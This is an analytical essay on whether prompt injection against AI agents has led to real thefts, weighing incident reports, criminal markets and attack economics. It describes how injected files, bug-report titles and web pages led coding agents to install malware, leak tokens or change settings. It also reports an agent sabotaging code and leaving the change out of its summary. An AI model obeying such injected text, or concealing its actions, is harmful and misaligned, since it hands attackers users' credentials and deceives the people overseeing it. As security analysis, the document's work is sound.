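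The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the fake site as the official one. No model did so when it also had the real site. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 treated the fake as official in one test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

An incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes an entry titled *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary attributes "financial losses" to these attempts, but Zscaler's report doesn't show any. Counting such entries as confirmed thefts would therefore give too high a number.

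Criminals have also started to sell injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the email-security company Proofpoint had seen such tools advertised on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same development for a wider audience in August. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work or that any buyer has stolen anything with them.

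A separate survey by the security firm Trellix suggests that this is still a small part of the market. According to @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？* (2026), the AI products Trellix saw on criminal forums in the first half of 2026 included tools for planning attacks and evading detection, chatbots without safety rules, stolen accounts for AI services, and software for cheating in job interviews, but the article mentions no injection kit.

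### Agents that obeyed

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, reported that a prompt injection had worked on a customer's agent. Coding agents look in their working folder for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers leave instructions about a project. The customer's agent was working in the Downloads folder and found an AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The file led the agent to try to install function-color, a malicious software package, but Forever's software blocked the installation.

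This is stronger evidence than a web page with hidden text, because a real agent on a customer's machine acted on a criminal's instructions. But Forever doesn't know how the file got onto the machine. The researchers assume a website saved it to Downloads, since websites can do that without asking. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage.

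The success rates reported in the press come from Forever's later experiments. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex followed the file's instructions in over 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program instead of the malware. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too. The file's length and dullness seem to have helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

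For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file, which told the agent to send its traffic through their server. When this worked, about half the time, they got the user's login token. TechRadar reports that the customer's file also told the agent to steal tokens, but in Help Net Security's account only the researchers' file did that. The token theft was a demonstration, while the customer's case was an attempt to install malware.

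A case from April 2026 may have gone further. According to the blog post *The Agent Did What You Told It Not To*, a developer copied a software project whose configuration prompted a coding agent to download and run AMOS, a program that steals passwords from Macs. The post credits the discovery to Field Effect, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, and says the credentials were stolen less than two minutes after the first download. If the account is accurate, this was a confirmed theft that began with an injection. However, a second-hand blog post is weak evidence for such an important claim, and it doesn't say whether anyone used the credentials.

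### What part injection played in supply-chain attacks

In a software supply-chain attack, a criminal tampers with software that other people install. Several of these attacks have involved AI agents, and press reports often treat them all as prompt injection. It matters whether the injected text gave the criminal access or the criminal already had it.

The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026 is probably the clearest case of an injection that gave an attacker access. The Cline project used a separate Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make the sorting agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Eight days after he published, someone used a stolen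 publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so it was available.

Khan believes that someone else found his test and used the same method against Cline. If so, injection played a part only in the theft of the token. The users who installed the bad version were not victims of injection, since an ordinary installation script ran on their machines whether or not they used an AI model. The script installed OpenClaw, which is a genuine agent program, not a password stealer. The attack harmed Cline, but there is no public evidence that the attacker made money from it.

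The attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, reversed the order, because malware was running on victims' machines before any AI tool was prompted. @IT, summarising a review by the security company Kaspersky, reports that in August 2025 the attackers used a flaw in an automated workflow to steal a publishing token, then released malicious versions of the Nx packages. Once installed, these looked for the AI tools Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q and started them with their approval requests turned off. The malware then prompted them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and hundreds of organisations lost thousands of secrets.

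That is a large and well-documented loss, but it is poor evidence of what injection can do, because the attackers were already running their own code on each machine and could have searched the files without a model. The models sometimes refused, and the malware had to wait for slow ones.

"Skills" are harder to classify. A skill is a set of instructions and programs that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Levi (2026) reports finding nine malicious skills with about 6,880 downloads on the marketplace for OpenClaw, and calls this the first documented supply-chain attack designed to compromise agents through their context window. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes skills that got agents to run a program that searched more than 100 locations for keys and passwords.

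But a user who installs a skill gives its author some authority over the agent, much as people do when they install a malicious app. jessicar's *Abuse of AI agents* describes a popular fake Twitter skill whose setup steps told users "(or their agents)" to install a program that was malware. Anyone who followed those steps by hand fell for an ordinary trick that didn't involve an agent.

The counts of malicious skills therefore measure more than injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the number the security company ESET blocked rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. ESET examined 900,000 available skills, so about 0.3% were malicious, but it did not count victims.

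Other attacks involve no prompt injection. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, linked to a known group of attackers, that causes a code editor to download and run a program when someone opens the project, without a model having to read or obey anything. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports, citing research by the security firm Check Point, that an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. The attacker had put instructions in a file to get past Claude's refusals, but this was a jailbreak because the agent was the attacker's own. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 wasn't prompt injection either, because no outsider had instructed the agents.

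The table sorts the main cases by what the evidence supports.

| Case | Criminal aim | Real agent obeyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal page found by Forcepoint | Likely | Not reported | None reported |
| Fake Python site found by Zscaler | Yes | Only in Zscaler's tests | None shown |
| AGENTS.md file found by Forever | Yes | Yes | Software blocked the installation |
| Password stealer attributed to Field Effect | Yes | Yes, according to a blog post | Credentials, according to the same post |
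| Cline | Unclear | Probably | Publishing token; no known theft from users |
| Nx | Yes | Yes, but malware was already running | Thousands of secrets |

None of these cases documents a criminal using an injection to take money from a victim. Kaspersky's review likewise found that confirmed successful compromises were still few. The review drew on Kaspersky's own incident data and on reports by Microsoft, Unit 42 and independent researchers.

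### From a message to money

A demonstration is finished once a harmless proof appears on the researcher's screen, but a criminal needs a victim and a profit. Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 emails containing the same injection. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Share that succeeds | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | – | 100,000 |
| An agent reads it | 5% | 5,000 |
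| The agent has access to something worth stealing | 20% | 1,000 |
| The model obeys and the action works | 1% | 10 |
| The criminal turns the result into money | 30% | 3 |

In a single multiplication:

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 3 thefts

A researcher usually chooses a product that reads outside text and has valuable access, which sets the second and third factors to 100%, and doesn't need the last factor. With the same model and 1% success rate, 100,000 attempts would give the researcher 1,000 successes.

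Suppose that agents spread until they read half of all email instead of 5%. The criminal then gets 30 thefts. If users also trust their agents more, so that 60% of them have access worth having instead of 20%, the criminal gets 90. Developers could meanwhile make the models ten times as resistant, cutting the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% and the number of thefts to 9. That is still three times as many as at the start. The measured attack success rates of the leading models have been falling, but they affect only one factor, and the spread of agents increases two others.

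The values of these factors are mostly unknown, but some evidence exists for coding agents. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, half of Forever's customers at least sometimes run an agent in their Downloads folder, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These customers buy software to monitor their agents, so they probably use agents more than most companies do.

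Two live tests suggest that many corporate agents will obey injected instructions. @IT describes an experiment called AgentJacking, in which researchers sent fake error messages to companies that use the monitoring service Sentry. When an agent read the log to find out what had gone wrong, it found an instruction to run a software package. Agents at more than 100 companies ran the package, which did nothing except contact the researchers' server.

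The other test used no injected text. Many websites now publish documentation for AI agents, and researchers found 120 sites whose documentation mentioned software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers then registered some of the names themselves. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, an agent at a Fortune 500 company installed one of their packages within an hour, and a few dozen more installations followed. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* adds that somebody else had already registered one such name to distribute real malware, though it isn't known whether anyone installed it. The agents had good reason to trust the documentation because it was the site's own, and the attacker controlled only the package.

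For coding agents at least, finding one that will run a stranger's code doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for criminals. These agents often have access to passwords and keys, which are easier to sell once stolen than a hijacked email assistant is to exploit. Trellix found a bot with a price list that automatically bought login cookies for Claude accounts. This may be why the most serious cases so far involve developers' machines.

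Payments are harder to profit from. At $3 per agent, the criminal behind the fake Python site would need 334 successful payments to earn $1,000, and a card company could close the account after the first complaints. Demanding more would earn more from each successful payment, but would be more likely to exceed a spending limit or trigger a request for approval.

A criminal could target one company whose assistant they know reads supplier emails and pays invoices, instead of sending 100,000 identical messages. The second and third factors would then be close to 100%. With the other invented figures unchanged, each message would have a 1% × 30% = 0.3% chance of success. A message would be worth $1.50 on average for a theft of $500, which hardly pays for the research, but $3,000 for a theft of $1 million. Large targeted thefts could therefore become worthwhile before mass attacks do, and they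 would produce few incidents to count.

### Whether the gap is unusual

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked a similar question about ordinary internet users in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most people had weak passwords and careless habits, and experts could describe many ways to rob them, yet most came to no harm in any given year. They argued that a criminal who attacks a million people needs a method that is profitable on average. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, so a criminal who knew the names of everyone's dogs could get into a few bank accounts. But learning the names of a million dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

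The same reasoning applies to prompt injection. An attack that works in a demonstration could still lose money for anyone who tried it on a large scale. The argument is weaker where automation makes each attempt almost free, as it may when a model writes the injections. It also doesn't cover attackers who want one particular victim or who don't care about money.

Data on ordinary software flaws suggest that the gap is normal. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, counted about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had used 4,183 of them, or 5.5%. If 20 demonstrated injection flaws each had the same independent chance of being exploited, the probability that attackers would use none of them would be:

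0.945²⁰ ≈ 32%

So the fact that no one is known to have exploited EchoLeak or the settings flaw in GitHub Copilot doesn't show that injection is unusually hard to exploit.

The comparison is rough, though. A demonstration includes a working attack, which most published vulnerabilities lack, and attackers are more likely to use flaws that have attack code. This suggests that 5.5% is too low a benchmark. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before anyone published it, so criminals never had years to attack unpatched machines, as they often do with an ordinary flaw. Counting individual flaws is also questionable, since a patch for one injection flaw usually leaves other routes open.

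### Why there are so few confirmed thefts

Easier methods probably explain most of the gap at present. A phishing email can work on anyone who reads it, and the criminal doesn't have to know which software the victim uses. Suppose people read half of the 100,000 emails, 0.2% of those readers give away a password, and the criminal makes money from 30% of the passwords. These figures, also invented, give 30 thefts, ten times as many as the injection. On these figures, a rational criminal would stay with phishing until agents read about half of all email, even if the injection worked in a demonstration.

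Criminals interested in AI also have easier options than injection. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model and logged more than 127,000 requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that in one of them, criminals sent the decoy a full set of instructions for breaking into other systems and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. They wanted a model to do the work at its owner's expense, and they only had to find one without a password.

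OpenAI made a similar argument about its product Codex. NVIDIA researchers had shown that a malicious software library could write an AGENTS.md file that made Codex sabotage a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little risk, because a developer who has installed a malicious library is already compromised. That is a fair reply to NVIDIA's attack, but it doesn't apply to the file in Forever's case, which may have come from a website.

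The evidence from criminal forums is mixed. The security firm Bitsight tracked 16 of them from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose 67%, while mentions of phishing fell 8.5%. This may be the start of a switch from phishing to attacks on agents, but the 67% includes mentions of agents as hacking tools as well as targets. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic, and a topic can be popular on a forum long before anyone earns money from it.

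Working defences explain less of the gap, though they do stop some attacks. In Zscaler's test, 22 of the 26 models didn't pay, and Codex refused the short version of the request to install malware. But if defences were the main reason for the lack of thefts, one would expect many skilled attempts that failed. Google found mostly pranks and experiments, which suggests that few skilled attackers were trying, at least on the public web. Good defences may already have discouraged them, but plenty of corporate agents in the AgentJacking and documentation tests had no effective defence. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

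Poor detection could hide some thefts. Kaspersky points out that security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as reading password files and running scripts, which a coding agent does all day. A company that finds its passwords for sale may never learn that an agent leaked them. The campaign that included function-color went unnoticed for about two years, even though it used an ordinary malicious package.

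The invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the three expected thefts occur independently, and victims trace and report one theft in ten. The public would then hear of 0.3 cases on average, and the chance of hearing of none at all would be:

e^(−0.3) ≈ 74%

So an absence of reports is compatible with a small number of thefts, but much harder to reconcile with a large number. With 100 thefts and the same reporting rate, we would expect ten reports, and the chance of none would be less than one in 20,000. Many security companies are also looking for the first well-documented theft by injection, which would bring them a lot of publicity. Their failure to produce one is some evidence that such thefts are rare. This evidence is stronger for stolen money than for stolen data, because owners tend to notice missing money sooner than a copied password.

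The remaining explanation is that criminals haven't had enough time. Companies have only recently given large numbers of agents access to their email, files and payments, and criminals need time to learn which attacks make money. The cases so far fit this explanation, since the first serious ones involve coding agents, which got broad permissions early. But delay could explain the absence of almost anything, so the explanation needs a prediction that can be tested. For example, confirmed thefts haven't yet spread from developers' machines to office assistants and shopping agents, but they should as those tools get similar access.

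### The forecast of a breach wave

David C's December 2025 warning for the NCSC is based on the history of SQL injection. The attack became known in the 1990s, he writes, but its use peaked only around 2010. By then, many websites relied on databases, but few had dealt with the risk. After about a decade of break-ins, developers adopted safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and he warns that if they don't design for prompt injection, "a similar wave of breaches may follow".

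The forecast is conditional and gives no date, so a year with few attacks can't refute it. If prompt injection followed the same timetable as SQL injection, it would not peak until the mid-2030s. Agents may spread faster than databases did, but we can't reliably calculate from this comparison how much sooner the peak would come.

There has been no wave in the months since. When David C wrote, the public record consisted mainly of demonstrations. It now also includes a probable theft of publishing credentials from Cline, a fraud site written for agents, tools for sale, and a customer's agent that Forever stopped while it was installing malware. One would expect to see such cases early in a wave, but also if injection remained a minor technique that a few criminals try occasionally. A series of break-ins at unrelated companies, each traced by investigators to injected text, would be much better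 evidence for the forecast.

If a wave of attacks does come, it may also end differently from SQL injection, which declined as more websites adopted parameterised queries. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so a decline would depend on companies limiting what their agents can do, a decision they would have to make again for each new agent.
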